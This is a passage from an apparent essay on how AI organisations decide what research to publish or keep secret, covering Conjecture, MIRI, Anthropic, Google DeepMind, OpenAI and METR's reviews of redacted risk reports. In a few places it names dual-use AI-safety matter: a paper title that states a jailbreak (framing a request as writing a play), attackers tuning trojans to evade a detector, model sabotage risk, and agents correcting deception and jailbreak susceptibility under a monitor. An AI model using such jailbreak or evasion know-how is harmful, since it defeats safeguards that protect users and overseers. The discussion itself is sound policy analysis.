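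Another commenter, who worked at Lightcone, objected to decisions by consensus in any organisation that has to move fast, and preferred to let one person decide or to let a group of a certain size veto the decision. The commenter thought that outside advisers would probably cause delays too, and could turn a decision of days into one of months, so Conjecture should ask them to commit to answering within a month, for example. The commenter also thought that the coordinator should answer simple questions about sharing on the same day, and requests to add a collaborator within two days, because researchers would otherwise stop asking and work without people who could have helped them.

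Conjecture had already defended some slowness, writing in the example of the informal gathering that the time the process takes is "a feature and not a bug". That defense is reasonable when someone wants to reveal a secret on impulse, but not when a project has waited months for a busy coordinator.

The same commenter worried that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret, and so would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. A second person with full access would solve this, but if each had a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that both would do so is only about 90%.

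Another suggestion was to prepare approved statements about the company's capabilities, so that staff would not have to work out on the spot what an answer might reveal. Conjecture's own advice was not entirely consistent. The company wanted staff to admit, when asked directly, that they were following a secrecy policy, but also said it was usually safer to avoid implying that hazardous information existed.

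One reader asked for a report after six months and noted that secrecy might make it hard to write one. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force or how many projects were released under it.

### Rules at other organisations

Conjecture published its policy partly as an invitation to other organisations. It argued that two groups with similar rules can speak more freely, because each knows what it may pass on and to whom. For a joint secret project, each organisation's coordinator has access, and both sides agree on who will settle disputes. The main penalty for an outside group that leaks is a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in a small field where everyone knew each other.

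Few alignment non-profits have described their rules in as much detail. OpenAI, which Axios still described as a non-profit in 2018, wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Clark said at the time that OpenAI was only beginning to work out how to do this. Orthogonal, a small organisation that studies the mathematical foundations of goal-directed systems, linked to Conjecture's policy when it announced its founding in 2023.

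Much of the field seems to rely on informal practice. According to one forum commenter, people in many alignment organisations share work internally first, think about possible side effects and then publish, sometimes in stages. This resembles Hubinger's arrangement more than MIRI's general rule, because they usually publish unless someone sees a problem.

### The case for publishing nothing

Tamsin Leake, Orthogonal's head of research, wants a much stronger norm. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asks alignment researchers to share both their results and their ideas about AI only in private conversations with people they trust. Leake thinks public posts should instead help people reason better or persuade capabilities researchers to stop.

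Leake's argument starts from the view that an aligned superintelligent AI is much harder to build than an unaligned one. Far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task, so Leake thinks almost any useful idea about AI will help them more than it helps alignment researchers. Even a sound plan for alignment becomes a plan for something dangerous if a developer changes a few details. Leake also thinks alignment researchers may on average reason better than capabilities researchers, and if so, they need other people's ideas less.

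Leake cares about which group succeeds first, and so counts even a small advantage to capabilities as a reason not to publish. Leake also doesn't accept prior publication as an excuse, because repeating an idea draws more attention to it. Leake admits that there is no good system for sharing research privately, and advises people without trusted contacts to keep their ideas to themselves.

Many readers disagreed. One replied that nobody can align AI without thinking about AI, and that talented people do not think well in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. The reader also asked where the boundary would lie, since music generators bring money into AI and the work of Alan Turing and Charles Babbage made computers possible.

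Another objection was that Leake overestimates the value of an idea on its own. Capabilities researchers see more ideas than they can try, and most of those ideas fail. They also rarely listen to an outsider who has neither strong experiments nor a reputation. The valuable part is knowing which ideas work. On this view, an untested remark on a forum does very little harm, but researchers have good reason to hesitate before publishing a method they have already shown will speed up training.

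A third reader compared the sizes of the two fields. Suppose that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that they are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would rise by only about 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and their own progress fell by half, the loss to safety would be 50%. Leake's concern with who finishes first makes the comparison simple. If secrecy slows safety by a fraction y and capabilities by a fraction x, the speed of safety relative to capabilities changes by a factor of

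(1 − y) / (1 − x)

Nondisclosure by default helps only if it slows capabilities progress by a larger fraction than it slows safety progress. If secrecy halves safety progress, a general ban would help only if safety publications were responsible for more than half of all capabilities progress, which is hard to believe when the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field. But private sharing might make the loss to safety much smaller than half, and a few unusual results might account for most of what safety publications contribute to capabilities. The calculation is therefore a better argument against withholding everything than against withholding those few results.

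Leake's answers to the critics were more moderate than the original post. Leake said the aim was to make people weigh the effects of publishing, because some overestimated the benefits and others published without considering the effects at all. Asked what was safe to publish, Leake named research on what goals to give an AI, along with subjects such as decision theory and infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI had written about publicly in 2020. Leake's list also included embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, but another participant thought someone could use that research to build dangerous systems.

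Private sharing has practical problems too. Readers suggested a forum that encrypts each post for chosen recipients, and another that records who opens each document and blocks anyone who reads too many. Others pointed out that people lose encryption keys and that a leaker can take screenshots. One sceptic thought that any private community large enough to compete with the leading laboratories would attract spies, and that dividing it up strictly enough to stop them would prevent the lively discussion that alignment needs. Newcomers would also struggle to earn trust if they could not publish work to show their ability.

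### Secrets that others do not believe in

Researchers who share ideas privately also need a rule for when they disagree about the danger. Suppose Alice tells Bob about an idea she considers an exfohazard, which is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if widely known. Bob thinks the idea is trivial. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* argues that Bob should still keep it to himself, because if everyone revealed whatever they thought harmless, either the truly dangerous ideas would get out too, or people would confide only in those who already agreed with them.

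Under the proposal, Bob may speak freely about an idea that he already knew or later discovers independently. Without this exception, a stranger could stop him from discussing even an ordinary subject such as birds by calling it dangerous. One reader feared that the rule would let any third party veto discussion of Alice's work, but others clarified that only the person who shares a secret can oblige the recipient to keep it.

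Another reader suggested a time limit. If Bob would have discovered the idea within a week anyway, Alice's warning should bind him for only a week. This is fairer to Bob, but he has to estimate when he would have discovered something he already knows. He may also be wrong about having discovered it independently, since what Alice told him could have influenced what he chose to research.

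## Publication review inside frontier laboratories

Unlike MIRI, a frontier laboratory has products to protect. It may also sincerely fear that publishing a method would speed up AI development or help an attacker. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues call publication policies an important priority for responsible laboratories, but say they are hard to design because AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk.

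In an internal publication review, a laboratory's staff must approve a paper before its authors release it. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from a few company statements, leaked internal pages and accounts from current and former employees.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes models generally better at tasks, for instance by making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods, such as RLHF, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests how well those methods work and includes interpretability. Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. It was also cautious about demonstrating what its models could do. It first trained Claude in spring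 2022 but began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

Sorting research by type is quick but not enough, as RLHF shows. Anthropic regards RLHF as safety research because the company's later methods depended on it, but RLHF also made models more useful and valuable. Soon after the statement came out, a reader on an online forum asked whether Anthropic should keep some of this work private too, and added that Anthropic's interpretability research had helped the designers of Hyena.

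Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a forum reply that the company decides on every release case by case: "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish." Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review.

Olah would not discuss which results Anthropic considers safe to publish, because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. He also did not say who carries out the infohazard review, what makes a case difficult or whether authors can appeal. The test he described resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's ratio standard but relies on judgement rather than measurement. It is unclear whether Anthropic still follows this procedure.

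Nick Joseph, another co-founder, made Anthropic sound more open. He said on a podcast that it publishes its safety research in as much detail as it can and invites other laboratories to reproduce it. A critic on the same forum doubted this, having counted only about five papers that year from a large safety team and found no commitment to publish safety research. The critic suspected that Anthropic was withholding work on preventing misuse and resisting adversarial inputs because competitors could copy it. Olah's test doesn't rule this out, since it blocks papers whose risks outweigh their benefits but doesn't require Anthropic to publish the rest.

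One participant offered a more innocent explanation. He had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to clear papers that were probably harmless but not obviously so. This is hearsay, but the mechanism is plausible. If a laboratory produces ten such papers a month and its reviewers can clear eight, 24 papers will be waiting after a year, even if nobody has objected to any of them. Another participant suggested that researchers might skip a burdensome review and start their next project, which would also keep papers private without anyone deciding that they should be.

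Anthropic has since promised more information about the risks of its models. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company plans to issue Risk Reports every three to six months, covering threats, evidence and precautions. Anthropic also says it will work towards comprehensive public review of the reports by outsiders. Publishing assessments of its own models' dangers is different from publishing a method that would make a competitor's model safer.

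### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google added a second review of papers to its existing check for trade secrets. It asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain "sensitive topics", Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December, based on internal pages and interviews with researchers. The topics included face analysis, the classification of people by race, gender or politics, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. They also included the oil industry, China, religion and insurance, which have little to do with whether a paper would help an attacker or speed up AI.

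The stated criteria were ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal. The ethical and regulatory criteria could cover some real harms, but the cases Dave and Dastin describe mainly concern Google's image.

| Subject of the paper | Change after company review |
|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | The authors removed all references to Google products. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation and polarisation, while the final paper said such systems can promote accurate information. |
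| Understanding a foreign language | The authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. |
| Language models that reproduce their training data | The authors removed a discussion of copyright and European privacy law. |

The paper on training data is the most useful of these for understanding a screen. It found that a language model could reproduce personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Someone could use that finding to extract private information, so a reviewer worried about misuse might have asked for a delay or for less detail about the method. According to Dave and Dastin, the authors instead removed the discussion of legal risk, after more than 100 emails with reviewers. Comparing a draft with the published version can therefore provide good evidence of what worried a reviewer, even if the reviewer never explained.

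The review became public during a dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she co-led an AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that mimics language. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether her paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Mitchell warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers on grounds other than scientific quality.

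Jeff Dean, then a senior vice-president, replied that Gebru's paper dwelled on harms without discussing efforts to address them. He also promised to improve the review process, saying that too many checks can become cumbersome. A faster review would help authors who were waiting for an answer, but it could still block papers for the reasons Mitchell objected to.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind in 2023. On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carries the opening of the report, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Authors often had to convince several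 staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

The scientists described the criteria as mainly competitive. Three former researchers said that Google DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, it did so because it did not want to appear hostile.

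DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to the summary of its reply in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. The blogger Berkowitz adds, from the company's side, that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that under the new rules researchers learned early which work they could publish, so they wasted less effort.

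Early guidance spares researchers a refusal after a year of work, but it also leaves less of a record. If a manager tells a team early on that a project is unpublishable and the team drops it, the team never submits a paper for the company to refuse. The company's count of refusals would fall even if the company had become more secretive.

Some staff have also left directly because of the restrictions. According to ITdaily, one researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer". A company that loses the researchers who care most about publishing will probably get fewer requests to publish, which again makes its review look less restrictive than it is.

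The leadership has changed since 2025, so the rules may have changed too. Fortune (2026) reported in August on the departure of Dean, by then the chief scientist, and on a reshuffle that left staff asking how much influence Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, would keep as chairman. It is unclear whether the six-month embargo is still in force.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's charter predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce its publishing, but it does not set out a procedure for deciding what to withhold. The staged release of GPT-2 showed how OpenAI might act on those concerns when releasing a model. It is much less clear how OpenAI reviews its research papers, including who approves them and on what grounds.

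Press reports describe conflicts over that review. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have problems over research they wanted to publish. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on how AI could damage the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

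OpenAI disputed this account, saying it had only widened the scope of its economic research, according to the *WIRED* report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* describes a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

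Dean had made much the same complaint about Gebru's paper in 2020. If a company holds back research such as a forecast of job losses until it has a solution to offer, the delay mostly protects the company and leaves workers and governments less time to prepare. Computer security researchers customarily wait for a fix before publishing a flaw because attackers could exploit it in the meantime, but nobody can exploit a forecast of job losses that way.

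OpenAI's published research cannot settle the dispute. In April 2026 its economists released a study which found that 18% of American jobs were at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, and that many of those were likelier to change or expand. Morningstar presented it as an answer to gloomier forecasts. The study may be sound. But suppose a team completes ten sound studies, five alarming and five reassuring, and the company publishes four reassuring studies and one alarming one. Readers who check every published study will find no errors but will still get the wrong impression of the team's overall findings.

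### When a laboratory reviews its reviewers

Laboratories also have some control over what outsiders publish about them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often needs information that a developer keeps private, such as how it trained a model. It receives this information under a nondisclosure agreement, and in return the developer reads METR's report before release. (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Cunningham now works there.)

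In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, emphasis or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that relied only on public access to the model, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

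The understanding protected METR's conclusions only as long as OpenAI chose to honour it. The conclusions OpenAI could block were also the ones an outsider without private access would find hardest to reach.

A month earlier METR had tried a better arrangement with Anthropic. The company had written a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that its models might act against their users or developers in ways that later contribute to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compares the full text with the version Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on four questions:

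1. How much had Anthropic removed, and what kind of information was it?
2. Did METR agree with the stated reasons?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
4. Did any redaction bear on a point where METR disagreed with the report?

Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR found that both reasons were genuine and that the redactions were fairly small. The redacted material covered training data filtering, training methods, differences between model generations, and the state of internal research. Anthropic marked each gap in the public text, so readers could see that it had not removed anything elsewhere.

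METR asked for more disclosure in one place, where its conclusions relied on private information from Anthropic. Its view of what Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, could do rested partly on an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train it. Its view that the conclusions also applied to the newer Opus 4.1 rested on details of how the two models differed. After METR's recommendation, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, but not the information itself. Readers therefore knew which part of the argument still required them to trust METR.

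The arrangement also let Anthropic admit a commercial motive for redactions rather than present them all as safety measures, because METR had agreed that protecting some trade secrets was legitimate. However, METR did not publish the reason for each redaction, so readers could not tell how many were commercial.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from another METR review, published in May 2026, and could veto the whole review because the process was still a pilot. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was critical enough to give Anthropic a reason to use those powers. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

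Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of 16 employees. For the most important question, the lowest available answer was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which falls far short of showing that the risk is very low. Anthropic had also written that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct this statement, and published one review of the original report and another that anticipated the corrections. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review.

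Anthropic allowed METR to publish these criticisms, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it did not use its veto to protect its reputation. METR endorsed the report's overall conclusion, and a review that found the model dangerous would have been a harder test. The public also sees only the reviews that a company allows. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if the review had not appeared. METR now wants such agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

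Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 without a full safety report and published a six-page summary three weeks later. British lawmakers accused it of breaking a public commitment. According to Fortune (2025), they also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. The public cannot notice that the results of an outside test are missing if it does not know the test took place.

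### Two motives for the same decision

If a laboratory discovers a way to train large models at half the cost, it has a safety reason to keep the method secret, because other developers would use the savings to build more capable models. It also has a commercial reason, because those developers are its competitors. Either reason could explain a decision to withhold the paper, so an outsider who hears of the decision learns almost nothing about the motive.

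Anthropic's stated reason for its rule on capabilities research may be the real one, but a company that cared only about profit could adopt the same rule and give the same reason. A six-month embargo is also ambiguous, because keeping a method from competitors gives the company a commercial advantage and also delays AI progress by preventing them from building on it.

The two motives recommend different decisions about other papers.

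| Paper | If the laboratory cares only about safety | If it cares only about profit |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train large models | Withhold | Withhold |
| A defence against jailbreaks that adds no capability | Publish, so that every developer can use it | Withhold, if safer products sell better |
| A fair test on which its own model does badly | Publish | Withhold |
| A flaw in a competitor's model | Tell the competitor, wait for a fix, then publish | Publish to gain an advantage, or withhold to avoid retaliation |
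| A dangerous biological result with no commercial use | Withhold | Indifferent |

How much an outsider learns from a refusal depends on how differently the two kinds of laboratory would treat the paper. Call them C for commercial and S for safety. When a laboratory withholds a paper, the odds that it is of kind C rather than kind S should change by a factor of

K = P(withhold | C) / P(withhold | S)

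Both laboratories would almost certainly withhold the cheaper training method, so K is about 1 and the odds barely change. For the unflattering test, suppose that laboratory C would withhold it 80% of the time and laboratory S only 5% of the time. Then K is 16, and an observer who began with even odds should think it about 94% likely that the motive was commercial. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory will usually have both motives, but they show why withholding one embarrassing paper can be stronger evidence of motive than withholding many papers on training methods.

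By this standard, the reports about Google are fairly strong evidence of commercial or reputational motives. There is little safety reason to remove YouTube from a paper on recommendations, or to hide an honest comparison in which Gemini does worse. The papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models are more ambiguous. A careful reviewer would also delay a paper about an unfixed flaw, but would tell OpenAI about the flaw and publish later, whereas a delay caused by fear of seeming hostile has no set end. The reports about OpenAI's economic research also suggest commercial or reputational motives, but they come from anonymous sources and the company denies them. Unhappy employees are also more likely to tell journalists about a suspicious refusal than about a justified one.

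There have been fewer such reports about Anthropic, and the critic's suspicion about work on adversarial robustness is hard to check. Another forum participant pointed out that publishing a defence can make a company's own systems easier to attack, so publishing even this kind of paper may reduce safety. One reader of that discussion estimated a 17% chance that in four years he would find it obvious that Anthropic had held back alignment research to win the race. He chose a low number partly because he expected the truth to remain unclear.

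A reputation for caution is also worth money. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, questioned Anthropic's claims about an unreleased system's ability to find security flaws. She said that withholding the system served the company's safety-first image while preventing experts from checking the claims. Another expert in the article thought the claims were substantial and did not think the decision was for show. Khlaaf's objection also applies to research papers, because announcing that a result is too dangerous to publish can be good advertising whether or not the result is dangerous.

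### Records that would separate the motives

A laboratory would reveal little by publishing only the total number of papers it refuses. The following invented figures describe one year at a laboratory where staff outside the product teams rate each submission's hazard and commercial value before anyone decides whether to publish it.

| Hazard | Commercial value | Submitted | Withheld | Share withheld |
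|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Low | High | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| High | Low | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| High | High | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The laboratory withheld 52 of 170 papers, or 31%. It could truthfully give safety as a reason for the 25 with a high hazard rating (seven in one row and 18 in the other). But commercial value also mattered a great deal. Among papers with low hazard, the laboratory withheld 55% of the commercially valuable ones and only 5% of the rest. At the 55% rate, it would have withheld about 11 of the 20 papers in the bottom row even if their hazard had been low. A list of official reasons would hide this, because a reviewer with both safety and commercial reasons can record only the more respectable one.

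The ratings have to come before the decision, because managers who rate a paper after refusing it can call it hazardous to justify the refusal. Even with early ratings, staff may learn which answer their employer prefers, and a small laboratory will have too few papers in each row for the percentages to mean much.

Refusals are also only part of what a screen does. All three papers in the table of Google's edits came out, so a count of refusals would have put them down as successes. A useful record would therefore include:

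- plans that managers discouraged before anyone wrote a paper;
- changes that reviewers required, sorted by reason;
- papers still waiting for a decision, and how long they have waited;
- embargoes, with the date or event that will end each one;
- results that the laboratory withheld from the public but shared with other developers.

The papers awaiting review would show whether Anthropic has the shortage of reviewers that people have described. Private sharing is a more direct test of a laboratory's motive for withholding research. If a laboratory fears that criminals would misuse a defence against jailbreaks, it can still give the method to other developers in confidence and lose only its commercial advantage. Refusing to do so would suggest that it withheld the method to protect that advantage. The test does not work for a cheaper training method, because the laboratory may want to slow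 the other developers' progress.

Publishing the number of withheld papers reveals much less than publishing their titles, some of which are hazardous in themselves. One forum participant gave the example of a paper called "Telling the AI it's writing a play defeats all existing safety RLHF", whose title describes the attack. A laboratory could avoid this risk by publishing only the number and letting an outside auditor read the papers.

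METR's four questions about redactions would suit such an auditor well. The auditor would not need to read everything. Suppose that a quarter of the refusals a laboratory attributes to safety were really commercial, and that the auditor could recognise them. A random sample of ten from a long list would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

It is hard to tell whether a laboratory withheld a paper for safety or for commercial reasons, since it could honestly withhold many of the papers in the bottom row of the table for either. An auditor could still check whether the ratings were fair and whether the laboratory treated low-hazard papers differently when they were commercially valuable. The laboratory would have to give up any power to veto the auditor's findings, because otherwise it could withhold those too.

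## Five research results put through each screen

The screens cover different harms. They also differ in who decides and in what happens if nobody does.

| Screen | Harm considered | Who decides | Default | Evidence needed | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance test | Capabilities externalities | The author, or a reviewer who adopts the test | Publication | Safety and capability scores before and after | Pass or fail, with no set consequence |
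| Questionnaire | Anything that speeds up capabilities or brings existential risks closer | The author | Publication | Written answers and ticked boxes | Publication, with or without the sheet |
| Attacker-defender test | Deliberate misuse | The researchers | None set | Estimates of who could use the result, who would have had it anyway, and whether a fix can spread | Publish, publish in part or withhold |
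| MIRI's rule | Help to capabilities research | MIRI, by an explicit decision | Internal | Usually a specific expected safety benefit | Keep internal or release |
| Conjecture's tiers | Faster progress towards human-level AI | Project members, a coordinator and, for public release, trusted outsiders | Secret, if the work could conceivably advance capabilities | None set, as release depends on consent | Secret, private or public |
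| Laboratory review | Varies from misuse to lost sales | The laboratory's staff | No release without approval | Mostly undisclosed | Publish, edit, delay or withhold |

The next table applies all six screens to the same five results. Laboratories differ too much for one verdict to cover them all, so the last column uses Anthropic's case-by-case review. "Rule" marks a verdict that follows from a screen's written terms, "inferred" marks a judgement about how people would probably apply those terms, and "actual" marks something Anthropic did.

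| Result | Balance test | Questionnaire | Attacker-defender test | MIRI's rule | Conjecture's tiers | Laboratory review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detector | Pass (rule) | Publish (rule) | Publish (inferred) | Release (inferred) | Public (inferred) | Publish (inferred) |
| Training on human preferences | Fail the stricter standard (rule) | Publish (rule) | Publish (inferred) | Hold (inferred) | Secret (rule) | Publish (actual) |
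| Interpretability finding | No verdict (rule) | Publish (rule) | Publish (inferred) | Hold (rule) | Secret (inferred) | Publish (actual) |
| Shared weakness in safeguards | No verdict (rule) | Publish (rule) | Delay (inferred) | Release (inferred) | Not covered (rule) | Delay (inferred) |
| Automated alignment researchers | Methods probably pass, agent software unmeasured (inferred) | Publish (rule) | Publish (inferred) | Hold (inferred) | Secret (rule) | Publish (actual) |

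The questionnaire gives the same verdict every time because no answer on the form stops publication. Only the answers differ.

### A detector of hidden triggers

The trojan detector is the easiest case. Using *Neural Cleanse* only to find trojans leaves the model unchanged, so the model's general capabilities can't rise, and any gain in detection passes even the minimal-externalities standard. The method can also help remove a trojan by retraining the model. For that use, the author would have to test the model's ordinary accuracy before and after retraining.

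An attacker could run a published detector on his own trojans and adjust them until it no longer catches them, just as a propagandist could use Grover's detector to filter articles. But defenders probably gain more from publication. The detector needs only a small set of clean examples, according to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, so a small company could check a model it had downloaded. If the researchers kept the method secret, that company might have no way to check the model.

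MIRI's reasons for secrecy barely apply to a trojan detector, which, like interval arithmetic, guards against errors without making anything faster. Purely because the two screens have different defaults, MIRI would still keep the paper internal until someone decided to release it, while an author using the questionnaire could publish the day the paper was finished.

### Training on human preferences

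RLHF would have failed the minimal-externalities standard if researchers had screened it before publication. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect capabilities externalities when developers train on preferences about general tasks, and they point out that search engines, advertising systems and machine translation already improve through human feedback. The verdict under the ratio standard would have depended on measurements that nobody had at the time.

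An author filling in the questionnaire would tick question 12, and also question 11, because summarising and answering questions were already ordinary capabilities tasks. The author could then publish. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* would keep the same work secret. The author and Conjecture would expect the same harm but reach different results because their defaults are opposite.

Shevlane and Dafoe's attacker-defender test gives a different result. A fraudster gains little from RLHF, because using it requires a model to train and many people to rate its answers, while developers can use it to teach models to refuse his requests. RLHF may also speed up AI development by making every developer's models more useful, but the test doesn't count this because it isn't misuse.

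MIRI could defend either publishing RLHF or keeping it internal. Its written rule allows release when there is a specific safety benefit, and training a model to follow instructions has one. But the rule exists because of fears about capabilities, and RLHF is the kind of work that raises those fears, so MIRI would more likely have kept it internal. Anthropic published a paper in 2022 on using human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite as an example of training on user preferences over general tasks.

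### An interpretability finding that suggests a better architecture

A reviewer reading the induction-heads paper in early 2022 could not have known that it would help inspire H3, a language-model design, later that year. The balance test gives no result because the paper describes existing models and proposes no new method, so there are no before-and-after scores to compare. The paper passes the attacker-defender test because a finding about how models continue patterns is no use to a criminal.

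By default, MIRI would keep the finding internal unless someone could name a specific safety benefit, and "we understand models better" is probably too general. That default rests on a forecast that an insight may have uses nobody can foresee. MIRI's *2018 Update* also contains an argument that favors publishing. Soares thinks people could reach human-level AI by trial and error without understanding it, just as evolution produced human minds without any understanding of how they work. If so, engineers need such insights less than alignment researchers do, although an insight could still save engineers years of trial and error.

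In a similar example from Conjecture's policy, an employee on a public project worries that some proposed experiments could have capability benefits. The policy suggests starting a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the experiments are, then making it public if they turn out to be safe. This compromise is sensible, but it works only if someone on the secret project thinks of the dangerous use. The people studying induction heads might have missed it because, unlike H3's designers, they were not trying to design a better architecture.

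If every reviewer had known about H3 in advance, the author would have ticked question 12, and Anthropic would have had a definite downside to weigh. But the downside was modest, because H3's new layer accounted for little of the design's lead over the Transformer, so Anthropic might reasonably have published anyway. The attacker-defender verdict would have stayed the same, because the harm that test covers does not include faster architectures.

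### A weakness shared by several companies' safeguards

A hypothetical paper reports that one kind of request gets past the safeguards of four named companies, without describing the request or giving examples. It proposes no method, so the balance test can't be applied to it. It wouldn't advance capabilities, so Conjecture's policy doesn't cover it either, and staff could treat it as public.

Even without technical detail, the report is an idea hazard, because it can help an attacker by convincing him that there is a weakness worth looking for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had thought there was a 25% chance of finding a weakness, and that it would work on only one system. A search would then open 0.25 systems on average. If the report convinces him that a weakness exists and works on all four systems, and he is skilled enough to find it, the same search opens all four and is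 worth 16 times as much to him.

The researcher can privately send the companies the details they need. Publication mainly warns customers and pressures companies that are slow to respond. The attacker-defender test therefore favours telling the companies first and publishing after they have had time to fix the problem. Conjecture's policy gives a different result because it doesn't cover misuse. If it did, Conjecture would probably also keep the report secret at first.

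MIRI's rule would probably allow release, because the report has an obvious safety benefit and doesn't raise MIRI's concern about helping capabilities research. The rule doesn't cover warning the companies first. A laboratory named in the report would probably delay publication, which is right for safety but also convenient for the laboratory. Setting a publication date in advance would make it harder to extend the delay for commercial reasons.

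### AI agents that carry out alignment research

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study done through an Anthropic fellowship programme. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that invents training methods and tests them. The methods were meant to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

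For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel, repeating these steps:

1. The agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
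4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the other agents to see.

The agents continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining safety gap that they closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

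A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's summary, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced safety researchers.

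Twenty-eight researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

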